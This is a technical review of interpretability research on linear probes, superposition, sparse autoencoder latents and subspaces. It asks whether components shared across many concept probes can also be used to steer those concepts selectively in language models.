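The rank, which is the number of independent directions among the weight vectors, is the only column that never changes. The effect is larger with thousands of entries, since a typical rotation spreads a weight vector supported on one neuron across all d coordinates.

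In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if two models produce the same output scores on every input, an invertible linear map connects their final hidden states, provided the states span the whole space and both output matrices have full rank. The outputs therefore give no reason to prefer one coordinate system over another at that layer. They also show that low-rank structure in a probe survives such a map, while sparsity generally doesn't. The argument is weaker inside feed-forward blocks, where the nonlinearity distinguishes the neuron basis from other coordinate systems.

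### Neurons can overlap without sharing meaning

In superposition, a model represents many concepts in overlapping directions, so unrelated concepts use the same neurons. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to h when a text is in French and (1, 1) when it contains a question. Neuron 1 holds French + question, and neuron 2 holds only question. The question probe has weights (0, 1), and the French probe has weights (1, −1). Both probes use neuron 2, although French text has no effect on it. The French probe needs neuron 2 only to subtract the question signal from neuron 1.

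Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how far this packing can go. They assume that h is exactly a sum of feature directions, and that a linear probe must recover every feature to within an error ε:

h = Σ z_i a_i, with |b_i·h − z_i| < ε for every feature i

Here z_i is the strength of feature i, between −1 and 1, a_i is the direction that the model uses to represent it, and b_i is its probe. There are m features in total, of which at most k are present at once. The requirement must hold for every possible combination of k features. Up to constants that depend on ε, the number of neurons d must satisfy the following:

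- With any decoding method, k log(m/k) neurons are enough.
- With linear probes, k² log m neurons are enough.
- With linear probes, at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k) neurons are necessary.

The first result is a classical one from compressed sensing, and the other two are new. They show that the number of neurons needed for linear readability grows roughly with the square of k, the number of features present together. It grows only with the logarithm of m, the total number of features, so the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons.

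Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m neurons are enough to represent m features when k are active at once. They assign each feature a random direction with entries of ±1/√d, where d is the number of neurons. With enough neurons, every pair of directions has an inner product below ε/k, so k interfering features can shift a reading by at most ε. For ε = 0.5 and five active features, this construction fits a million features into about 5,500 neurons. A trillion features would take twice as many neurons, and a million features with ten active at once would take about 22,000.

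The proof of the lower bound uses an m × m table of the products b_i·a_j. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and the table's rank is at most d. If all the other entries were very small, the rank would have to be high, so when d is too small, every sizeable group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. By a result from graph theory, some probe then has this much interference from each of 2k features. At least k of them shift its reading in the same direction, and an input with those k features exceeds the error limit. The same bound holds if features are either present or absent and each probe's reading only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold.

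The lower bound also applies to a shared set. If T probes read only u neurons, the other neurons don't affect them, so u replaces d and T replaces m in the bound. The set must then grow at least as fast as log(T/k), where k is the number of the T concepts that can occur together. This growth is slow, so the theory allows a small shared set when T is very large. It gives little reason to expect one for a small bank of probes. For a hundred concepts with two present at once, the random construction takes about 295 neurons, more than the hundred needed to give each concept its own. Concepts with common parts, such as "female" and "female soccer player", may need fewer neurons than the bound implies, because they can't occur in every combination.

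These results show what can fit, but they don't establish what training produces. They do show that neuron overlap can be poor evidence that features are related. In the random construction, every probe has a non-zero weight on every neuron, so the supports of any two probes overlap by 100%, even if their features are unrelated.

A high cosine between two probes does not show that their features are related. Garg and colleagues add one fixed vector to all the representation directions and another to all the probes. With suitable lengths, any two probes then have a cosine of about 0.9, and each probe is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's direction. The readings stay accurate, though the construction needs many more neurons. These effects disappear if all the vectors must have length 1 and the error is small. The Mahalanobis cosine between probes for two independent features would still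 be low here, because their outputs are uncorrelated.

### Splitting and absorption enlarge the shared set

SAE latents are meant to undo superposition, but training doesn't always produce one latent per concept.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested SAE latents on the first letter of a word, a concept whose labels are never in doubt. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B showed feature splitting: it represented "starts with L" with two latents, one active on tokens that begin with a lower-case l and the other on tokens that begin with a capital L. To find more cases, they trained sparse probes on an increasing number of latents and counted a split whenever one more latent raised the F1 score by over 0.03. Adding a second latent clearly raised the score for L but barely changed it for N.

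If all 26 letters split this way, the letter probes would need 52 latents instead of 26. A probe for capital letters would need 26 of those latents instead of one of its own, so it would overlap with every letter probe, whereas without splits it would overlap with none. The union support would nearly double, from 27 latents to 52.

Absorption is harder to notice. The same family of SAEs has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's. Because the "short" latent is about five times as active, it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short", but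 switching it off had little effect if they first removed its "starts with S" component.

The sparsity penalty causes this. The word "short" always starts with S, so one latent can represent both the word and its first letter, which lowers the penalty as much as using a single latent for "female soccer player" does. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE found all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present.

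A complete probe for "starts with S" therefore needs the main latent plus every latent that has absorbed part of the concept. If the main latent covers 80% of the words and twenty others cover 1% each, the probe needs 21 latents. A ranking by difference of means would probably miss the twenty because each is rarely active, and a sparse probe would then fail on those words. The "short" latent would also be useful to probes for adjectives and for small size. All three probes would share a component only because one word belongs to all three categories.

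Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and their measure probably underestimates it. Absorption was more common in larger SAEs and in sparser ones, so training a bigger SAE is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Bundling makes it look smaller

A narrow dictionary can have the opposite fault of merging two concepts into one latent. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) show in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that this can be the best choice when the concepts often occur together.

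Their simplest case has three concepts, i, j and k, and an SAE with only two latents, both of which may be active at once. The SAE could have one latent for j and one for k, and leave out i. Or it could bundle i and j into one latent and give the other to k. The reconstruction error is the expected number of concepts that the SAE misses or wrongly adds. Comparing the two options, bundling has the lower error if

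p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk

where p_ij is the probability that exactly i and j are present, and so on. The left side is the probability that j occurs with i, and the right side is the probability that j occurs without i. Bundling therefore wins if more than half of the texts about j are also about i. If j occurs with i in 6% of texts and without i in 3%, the bundled dictionary makes fewer errors, although its latent can't tell the two concepts apart.

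Probes for i and j would then share a latent, which would keep the union support small. But the shared latent would reflect how often the concepts occur together in the SAE's training text, and a probe for j that relied on it could give false positives on texts that contain only i. Testing the probes on texts that contain one concept but not the other would reveal this.

The proof assumes perpendicular concept directions, concepts that are either present or absent, and latents that are plain sums of concepts. Mencattini and colleagues don't claim that real SAEs follow the exact inequality, and they can't measure bundling in real SAEs because nobody knows the true list of concepts. Something similar to bundling might explain part of the overlap that Brinkmann and colleagues found between masculine gender and singular number.

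### Latents that change with the input or the training run

A shared set is only useful if its latents stay active when the concept is present. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested a closely related requirement with 200 nouns, each preceded by up to five adjectives. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents that were active on the noun alone switched off when adjectives were added, and the losses grew with the number of adjectives. If latents behaved like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow".

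Some of the loss is mild. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable in earlier layers, and most of these were just below the threshold at the noun. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed the same pattern. Bolik and colleagues counted weak and strong latents equally, but a probe may depend mostly on the strong ones.

Still, the result is a reason to keep some redundant latents. Suppose each latent for a concept has a 30% chance of switching off in an unusual context. A probe with one latent would fail in 30% of those contexts. If the concept had five interchangeable latents that switched off independently, all five would be inactive in only 0.2% of those contexts. The smallest set that works on the training texts may therefore be too small for other texts, so researchers should choose the set using texts with varied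 wording.

SAEs trained with the same settings and data can learn substantially different latents if they start from different random weights. *Beyond SAEs* measures this by pairing the latents of two runs and comparing each pair's directions and activations. For ordinary SAEs, across two small language models and two vision models, paired directions had an average cosine of about 0.71 and paired activations had an average correlation of about 0.57.

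The paper's own method, ConSDL, raises these figures to 0.84 and 0.78. It replaces the encoder with a small optimisation problem, solved for each activation vector h, to find the sparse activations z that best rebuild h from the current dictionary. It then readjusts the non-zero activations without the sparsity penalty, which makes them too small. A further penalty discourages similar directions from being active on the same input. Without this penalty, a dictionary of 12,288 latents for Pythia-160M contained 3,191 duplicates, so two probes could easily have picked different copies of the same latent.

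On the 113 classification tasks, probes with five ConSDL latents had an average AUROC of 0.78 in Pythia-160M and 0.79 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.80 for the best SAEs, so the gain in consistency reduced accuracy only slightly. But ConSDL tends to learn more specific latents. An ordinary SAE had one latent for baseball, while ConSDL had several, for team names, pitching and field positions. A probe for sport would probably need more of these latents, so a more repeatable dictionary could lead to a larger shared set. ConSDL also takes more computation than an ordinary SAE, and the largest language model in the tests had only 160 million parameters.

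This limits what researchers can conclude from a list of shared latents. If a study finds twenty latents that serve a hundred probes, and each has a 70% chance of having a close match in a second dictionary, about fourteen will reappear. This hardly matters for monitoring, because developers can keep using the first dictionary. To support a claim about the model, researchers should train several dictionaries, repeat the selection in each, and report how much the set's size and membership vary. If the set always has about twenty members but they differ each time, that would suggest that a small set is enough, but it wouldn't show that the model itself uses those twenty units.

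### Learning the directions together with the probes

Instead of accepting the neurons or latents as given, a method can look for coordinates in which the probes share as much as possible. Argyriou, Evgeniou and Pontil proposed this for many regression or classification tasks, under the name of convex multi-task feature learning. They write each weight vector as w_t = Ua_t, where U is a rotation that all the tasks share, and minimise

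Σ_t L_t(Ua_t) + λ ( Σ_j ‖A_j‖ )²

The columns of A are the vectors a_t, and A_j is row j of A. The penalty is the square of the L2,1 penalty, which sets whole rows to zero. Each row now corresponds to a learned direction instead of a neuron. If only five rows of A are non-zero, all the probes use the same five directions.

Searching over U and A together is not a convex problem, but it has an equivalent that is convex:

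Σ_t L_t(w_t) + λ Σ_t w_tᵀ D⁻¹ w_t

Here D is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues may add up to at most 1. They act as a budget. If D gives a direction a share q, a weight of size v along that direction adds λv²/q to the penalty, so weights are cheap along directions with a large share. A direction with no share is closed to every probe. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

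1. Keep D fixed and train each probe separately with its squared penalty.
2. Keep W fixed and set D = (WWᵀ)^½, divided by the sum of its eigenvalues.

The second step gives more of the budget to directions that the probes already use, which lowers the penalty on those directions in the next round. With the best D, the penalty equals λ times the square of the sum of the singular values of W. The singular values are the lengths of the rows after the rotation that minimises the sum of those lengths, and the number of non-zero singular values is the rank of W. For probes A and B in the table above, the sum of the singular values is 1.12 in both coordinate systems, whereas the L2,1 penalty rises to 1.58 when the coordinates are rotated.

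A small number of directions is weaker evidence of sharing than a small number of latents, because T linear probes can never span more than T directions. Finding a common set of a hundred directions for a hundred probes is therefore no evidence of sharing. Because separately trained probes contain noise, their weight vectors almost always span all T directions. A more useful measure is the smallest number of directions the probes can use before their accuracy drops.

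### The probe-visible quotient

Lee and Kondor describe the shared space without choosing coordinates for it. For a bank of linear probes, they define the probe-invisible subspace as the set of changes to an activation vector h that leave every probe's output unchanged. They treat two activation vectors as the same if their difference lies in this subspace, and call the resulting space the probe-visible quotient.

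Suppose the bank consists of two probes with weights (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Adding (1, −1, 0) to an activation vector changes neither output. For example, (2, 2, 5) and (3, 1, 5) both give outputs of 4 and 9, so they count as the same point in the probe-visible quotient. This quotient has two dimensions, although the original space has three. In general, the quotient has as many dimensions as W has independent columns.

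Lee and Kondor prove that if two models support the same family of probe outputs on the same inputs, and different probes within each bank give different outputs, then the models' quotients match exactly, through a map that the outputs determine. This holds even when the models' activation vectors have different lengths. The number of dimensions that a bank of probes can detect is therefore a property of the concepts and inputs, unlike the number of neurons in its union support. Lee and Kondor used this idea to transfer safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples for Mistral-7B.

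A linear probe added to the bank later can read from the existing quotient space only if its weight vector is a linear combination of the old probes' weight vectors. Otherwise it responds to some change that the old probes can't detect, and the space needs another dimension.

### Measured subspaces

Two studies have both used principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines, to measure how much the spaces of different tasks overlap. For example, two perpendicular walls that meet in a corner have principal angles of 0° and 90°, because they share one line and are otherwise perpendicular.

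In *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues trained probes for nine tasks on five versions of BERT at many points during training. The tasks ranged from parts of speech to sentiment and question answering. A probe for a task with c classes has c weight vectors, which span the subspace for that task. Linguistically related tasks shared information throughout training. They shared most during the phase of fastest learning, and their subspaces moved apart later as the tasks specialised. A snapshot from that phase might therefore suggest a larger common set than the finished model has.

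The versions of BERT differed in their random starting weights. Across versions, subspaces at the same point in training were more than 80° apart, so directions from one model can't be used directly in another. This fits Lee and Kondor's argument that models can behave the same way but have different coordinates.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied 108 concepts in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as digits, carries and partial products. They used three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and read h at the equals sign, just before the answer. For each concept, they averaged h for each of the concept's values and kept the directions along which these averages differed by more than chance. The subspaces spanned by these directions had a median of nine dimensions.

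Between 78% and 91% of concept pairs were closer than chance, meaning that the smallest angle between their subspaces was more than 10° below the fifth percentile for random subspaces of the same size. This test is fairly easy to pass, because two nine-dimensional subspaces need only one direction nearly in common. As with the correctness probes, random directions probably set the chance level too low. Pairwise closeness also doesn't determine how many dimensions the concepts span together, which for the 51 addition concepts could be anything from about nine to several hundred.

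Arithmetic also links many of the concepts by definition. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the units digits is 21, which fixes both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. To test whether each concept had its own structure, Kumar and colleagues fitted geometric shapes such as helices to the activations, removed the subspaces of related concepts, and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape did not increase after the removal, and they classed the shape as inherited from the related concepts. This rule is likely to class the shape of any concept that is a function of another as inherited, so the 81% partly reflects the rules of arithmetic. The result is still the clearest case of different concepts sharing directions, and it suggests that sharing is most extensive where one concept determines another.

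### Few components or readable ones

| | Neurons | SAE latents | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that T linear probes can need | d | The whole dictionary | T or d, whichever is smaller |
| What a person can inspect | Texts that activate the neuron, often of unrelated kinds | A short description, possibly with hidden exceptions | Texts with high scores, but no preferred axes to label |
| Overlap without common meaning | Superposition | Bundling, latents for single words | Concepts with linked labels |
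| Common meaning without overlap | Near-copies | Splitting, duplicates | Weights along directions that hardly vary |

Directions give the smallest sets, often by a wide margin. Stammer and colleagues needed 94 latents to sort news stories into four topics, while a linear classifier uses at most four directions. But those directions are hard to inspect. Each mixes thousands of neurons, and the probes work equally well under any rotation within the shared space, so there is no natural set of axes to describe. Someone who wants to know why a monitor raised an alarm would learn more from the 94 latents, if their descriptions are accurate.

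Unlike latents, neurons are part of the model and don't change when someone retrains a dictionary, but superposition makes them a poor basis for claims about shared meaning.

Counting features in more than one unit would make it easier to interpret claims that many probes share a small set. If a hundred probes need only ten directions but 500 latents, the concepts probably have a lot in common, which the dictionary has split across many latents. If they need nearly a hundred directions but read from the same 200 neurons, the overlap in neurons is more likely to come from superposition. The case for a shared set of meaningful features is strongest when the probes need few directions and few latents, and when similar latents reappear in a second dictionary.

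## Whether shared components for reading a concept also steer it

Most of the evidence so far is about reading concepts. Developers who have a small set of components for monitoring may also want to use it for steering, which means changing a component's activation to change the model's output. A component that works well for one purpose can be useless for the other.

### Why reading and steering can come apart

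A probe can read a concept from a component that merely correlates with it, but steering requires a component that the model's later layers use. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both track past tense, but the later layers use only neuron 2 to produce a verb. If neuron 1 is less noisy, a sparse probe will select it, and changing that neuron will have no effect on the verb.

Even when the later layers use the right components, a probe's weights can be a poor guide to changing those components. In the earlier superposition example, French text adds (1, 0) to h, a question adds (1, 1), and the French probe has weights (1, −1). Since (1, −1) = 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1), adding the probe's weights to h adds two units of French but also removes one unit of question. Adding (1, 0) instead changes only French. An SAE has separate directions for reading and writing, reading each latent with a row of the encoder and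 writing it with a column of the decoder.

A small shared set also limits how many concepts a developer can steer separately. Suppose three probes read two components with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the later layers use the same weights. Any edit to the two components that leaves the second and third readings unchanged also leaves the first unchanged, so a developer can't steer the first concept alone. An edit to u components has only u adjustable numbers, so at most u concepts can be steered without affecting any others. If a hundred probes all read from twenty latents, a developer can steer at most twenty of their concepts this way.

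### Latents that detect and latents that control

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the same SAE latent both detects a concept and controls it. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output layer. The latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they raised the latent's activation on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token that ranked highest in the model's predictions. If this token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

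P = (1 − r/V) · p

and the output score is the increase in P.

In the first half of the layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, latents tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. The pattern reversed in the last third of the layers, and both scores were low in between. Latents rarely scored high on both. For example, one latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but raising it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and raising it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

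Like Brinkmann and colleagues, researchers often take latents for probing from a middle layer, where few latents have a strong direct effect on the output. However, the output score counts only tokens on the latent's own list, so it would miss a latent that changes the text less directly.

Arad and colleagues also used the output score to choose latents for AxBench, a steering benchmark. Keeping only latents with a score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to AxBench's own earlier results for SAEs, which were lower. The filter only discards weak latents, so it doesn't help with a concept whose latents all have low scores.

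### Four concepts in the same sentences

Studies of steering usually change one concept and measure only that concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, also measured the effects on several other concepts. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make two concepts correlate, for example by including more sentences that were both positive and about science.

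The researchers used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs; SpADE, which activates latents according to their distance from the activation vector; and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between the activation vectors of two sentences. They also tested public SAEs trained on natural text. For comparison, they trained a logistic probe for each of the 11 concept values, such as "past" or "science". These probes generally tracked the labels much better than the best single latent, until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached 0.9.

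Mueller and colleagues then used two scores to describe how concepts and latents line up. A classifier predicts each of K concepts from all M latents. R_ij is the importance of latent i for predicting concept j, scaled so that each column of R adds up to 1. Dividing each row by its own sum gives P_ij, the share of latent i's total importance that belongs to concept j. The scores are

disentanglement of latent i: D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

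completeness of concept j: C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_M R_ij

D_i is 1 if latent i matters for only one concept, and 0 if it matters equally for all concepts. C_j is 1 if concept j depends on a single latent, and 0 if it depends equally on all latents. The table gives a worked example with four latents and two concepts.

| Latent | Importance for tense | Importance for voice | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
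| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Completeness | 0.32 | 0.77 | |

Only latent 3 serves both concepts, and it isn't very important for either, so the latents are mostly disentangled. Tense has low completeness because latents 1 and 2 each carry a large part of it.

In the real SAEs too, completeness was relatively low, while disentanglement was high for every type. The models' neurons did not have high disentanglement. For most types of SAE, k-sparse probes levelled off at about ten latents, but probes on the ReLU SAEs were still improving. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, a concept that depended equally on ten of them would have a completeness of 0.75, so the low completeness suggests that many more than ten latents carry a little information about each concept.

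High disentanglement is a problem for a shared feature set, because a hundred concepts with ten latents each would then need a thousand latents. But the four concepts in this study have no obvious parts in common, so they are less likely to share latents than concepts such as "female" and "female soccer player".

### Steering one concept moves the others

If a latent matters for only one concept, steering it should change only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues found the latent that correlated most with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

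Let S_ij be the change in value j after steering the latent for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of latent i: |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ij|

independence of value i: |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ji|

The sums leave out all values of the concept that i belongs to, so an effect of the "news" latent on "science" doesn't count as a side effect. Selectivity is high if a latent changes little besides its own concept value, and independence is high if the latents for other concepts hardly affect that value. The table gives the averages for SAEs trained on data with a low or high correlation between science and positive sentiment.

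| SAE | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the side effects combined. The other concepts have seven to nine values in total, so at a selectivity of 0.25 the average side effect is about half as large as the intended effect. At 0.84, the best average in the table, it is about 15% as large. Some latents scored higher, up to 1.29. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently change selectivity. The scores somewhat exaggerate the problem, because pushing towards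 past tense also pushes away from present tense and so counts twice.

To test whether the side effects came from interactions between latents, the researchers also steered two latents at once. Suppose steering the "science" latent raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.5, and steering the "positive" latent raises them by 2. Without interaction, steering both should raise them by 2.5. Such sums predicted the measured changes almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Each latent therefore has its own side effects, and these add up. This means that a lack of interaction between two features doesn't show that either can be steered selectively.

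Additive side effects should at least be predictable. A developer who knew S could try to combine edits so that the unwanted changes cancel, if the set contains enough latents with different effects.

The choice of latents might also contribute to the problem, since those that correlate best with a concept may detect it without influencing the output. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with latents chosen for their estimated effect on the final-layer probes. Steering became much stronger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly, so choosing latents that control the output does not necessarily make steering more selective.

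The size of the edit may be part of the problem, because an activation five times higher than any in the training data takes the model far outside its normal range. The final-layer probes performed at chance on concepts they weren't trained for, which the researchers take as evidence that the probes didn't cause the side effects. However, the researchers tested this on ordinary sentences, and the probes may respond differently to such extreme activations. The scores also come from the final layer, and the paper gives only a few examples of changes in the text.

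When a concept depends on ten latents, steering only one also leaves out most of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing latents only by their statistical association with a behaviour was suboptimal for steering. Latents that pointed in a similar direction to a probe tended to steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. Including the other parts of a split concept could therefore help, and the smallest set of latents sufficient for reading a concept may be too small for steering it.

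### General truth directions and multilingual latents

A component that is useful in many domains might seem the natural choice for steering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested this with the general and domain-specific truth directions from stratified INLP. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers added each direction, multiplied by −2, to the output of the feed-forward block at layer 15. They used 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured the change in

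log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

| Direction | All questions, average change | Most confident tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | +0.05 | about +0.10 |
| General | −0.07 | about −0.11 |

A change of +0.05 makes the correct answer only about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The researchers describe these effects as modest and say that they change the model's confidence without reliably changing its answer. The domain-specific directions that helped made the wrong answer less likely rather than making the correct one more likely.

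The general direction's effect was slightly larger than the average domain-specific effect, but had the opposite sign. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that general directions are only combinations of specific ones. If so, the model may use only the specific ones, which would make general directions good for monitoring but not for steering. However, the size of the effect shows that the general direction does influence the model. A simpler explanation, which they also offer, is that the test favoured the specific directions because it used factual questions, which resemble most of the domains, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

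Results on grammar are more encouraging for shared components. Brinkmann and colleagues impaired probes for many languages at once by ablating shared latents, but this didn't show that the model uses those latents to generate text. They therefore also steered Llama-3-8B while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one multilingual latent each for tense, gender and number, and set it to a multiple of its highest observed activation. They then ran the unmodified model on the translation and checked whether the probe's prediction for that concept had changed. Steering a single latent was often enough to change the prediction, for instance by replacing a feminine pronoun with a masculine one, and the predictions for the other concepts seldom changed.

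These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Mueller and colleagues, because the tests of selectivity differ. A side effect half as large as the intended effect lowers the score in Mueller and colleagues' test but may be too small to change a probe's classification in Brinkmann and colleagues'. The translation experiment also involved more manual work, since the researchers picked latents by hand for their clear activation patterns and had to tune the intervention strength for particular concepts and languages. Even so, some interventions failed or produced degenerate text. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some latents with a large effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on what the model wrote.

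### Training a component to change one attribute

A method can train components for selective steering from the start, instead of choosing them for reading and hoping that they also steer. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an objective for this, along with a benchmark of entities that have several attributes, such as a city's country, language and continent.

The method learns a subspace for each attribute. To test the one for "continent", it takes the activation vector h for Paris and replaces the part inside the subspace with the corresponding part of the vector for Tokyo:

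h′ = h_Paris + Π(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

Here Π keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. If the prompt asks for the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". If the prompt asks for the language, it should still answer "French". With K attributes, the training loss for attribute A is

L = L_Cause(A) + 1/(K − 1) · Σ L_Iso(A*), summed over the other attributes A*

L_Cause is the cross-entropy for giving Tokyo's value when the prompt asks about A, and L_Iso is the cross-entropy for keeping Paris's value when the prompt asks about A*. A joint penalty favours components that many probes can use, whereas L_Iso penalises any component that changes the answers to other questions.

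The benchmark score averages how often an intervention successfully changes the target attribute and how often it leaves other attributes unchanged. An intervention that does nothing would score about 50%, because it never changes the target but leaves all other attributes alone. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with components chosen in different ways.

| Components | How the method chooses them | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
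|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | No selection | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | Probe with an L1 penalty | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace | Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neurons | Intervention, target only | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Neurons | Intervention, target and isolation | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Subspace | Intervention, target only | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Subspace | Intervention, target and isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

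The SAE row directly tests whether components selected by a sparse probe also steer, and they did slightly worse than no intervention would. This is partly because the intervention also introduced the SAE's reconstruction errors. But the adversarial probe's subspace did little better, even without such errors.

The best method used only 4% of the dimensions for an attribute, or about 164 out of 4,096. The six attributes of a city would therefore need at most 984 dimensions, and fewer if their subspaces overlap. All five supervised methods, whatever their objective, struggled to separate country from language and latitude from longitude. This may be a property of the model's knowledge, since if Paris were in Japan, we would expect people there to speak Japanese.

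Later work has kept RAVEL's test but changed how methods find the components. Karvonen and colleagues adapted it to SAEs by learning a mask that decides which latents to transfer, so the selection no longer depends on a probe. *HyperDAS* (2025) automates the search for features with a second neural network. Using *MIB*, a broader benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) again found that subspaces trained with interventions performed best, and that SAE latents were no better than neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in a shared task built on that benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) learns regions of activation space without labels, then selects among them for each attribute. Its method beat the other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with supervised ones.

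Reducing feature splitting doesn't seem enough to make steering more selective. *C²R* (2026) trains SAEs with less splitting and absorption, which should give more complete concepts, but their RAVEL scores were comparable to ordinary SAEs' scores.

The newest of these methods removes the need for correct answers. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, have the researcher list the possible answers and state when an intervention should change them. For RAVEL, the rule is

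target = γ · q(source) + (1 − γ) · q(base)

where q is the probability the model gives to each listed answer, and γ is 1 if the prompt asks about the chosen attribute and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, training pushes the model towards Tokyo's answer, and with γ = 0 it pushes the model to keep its answer for Paris. The rule therefore combines RAVEL's two goals, and the targets come from the model's own predictions. At equal data and training budget, the method performed on par with supervised training on *MIB*.

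Muratore and Mathis also trained the subspace to produce requested answers without copying from a second prompt, and it did so in 94.8% of held-out cases. A single subspace can therefore be used both to locate a variable and to control it, if it is trained for both. Applying this to a bank of probes would require an objective that also rewards sharing components across concepts, while still penalising side effects.
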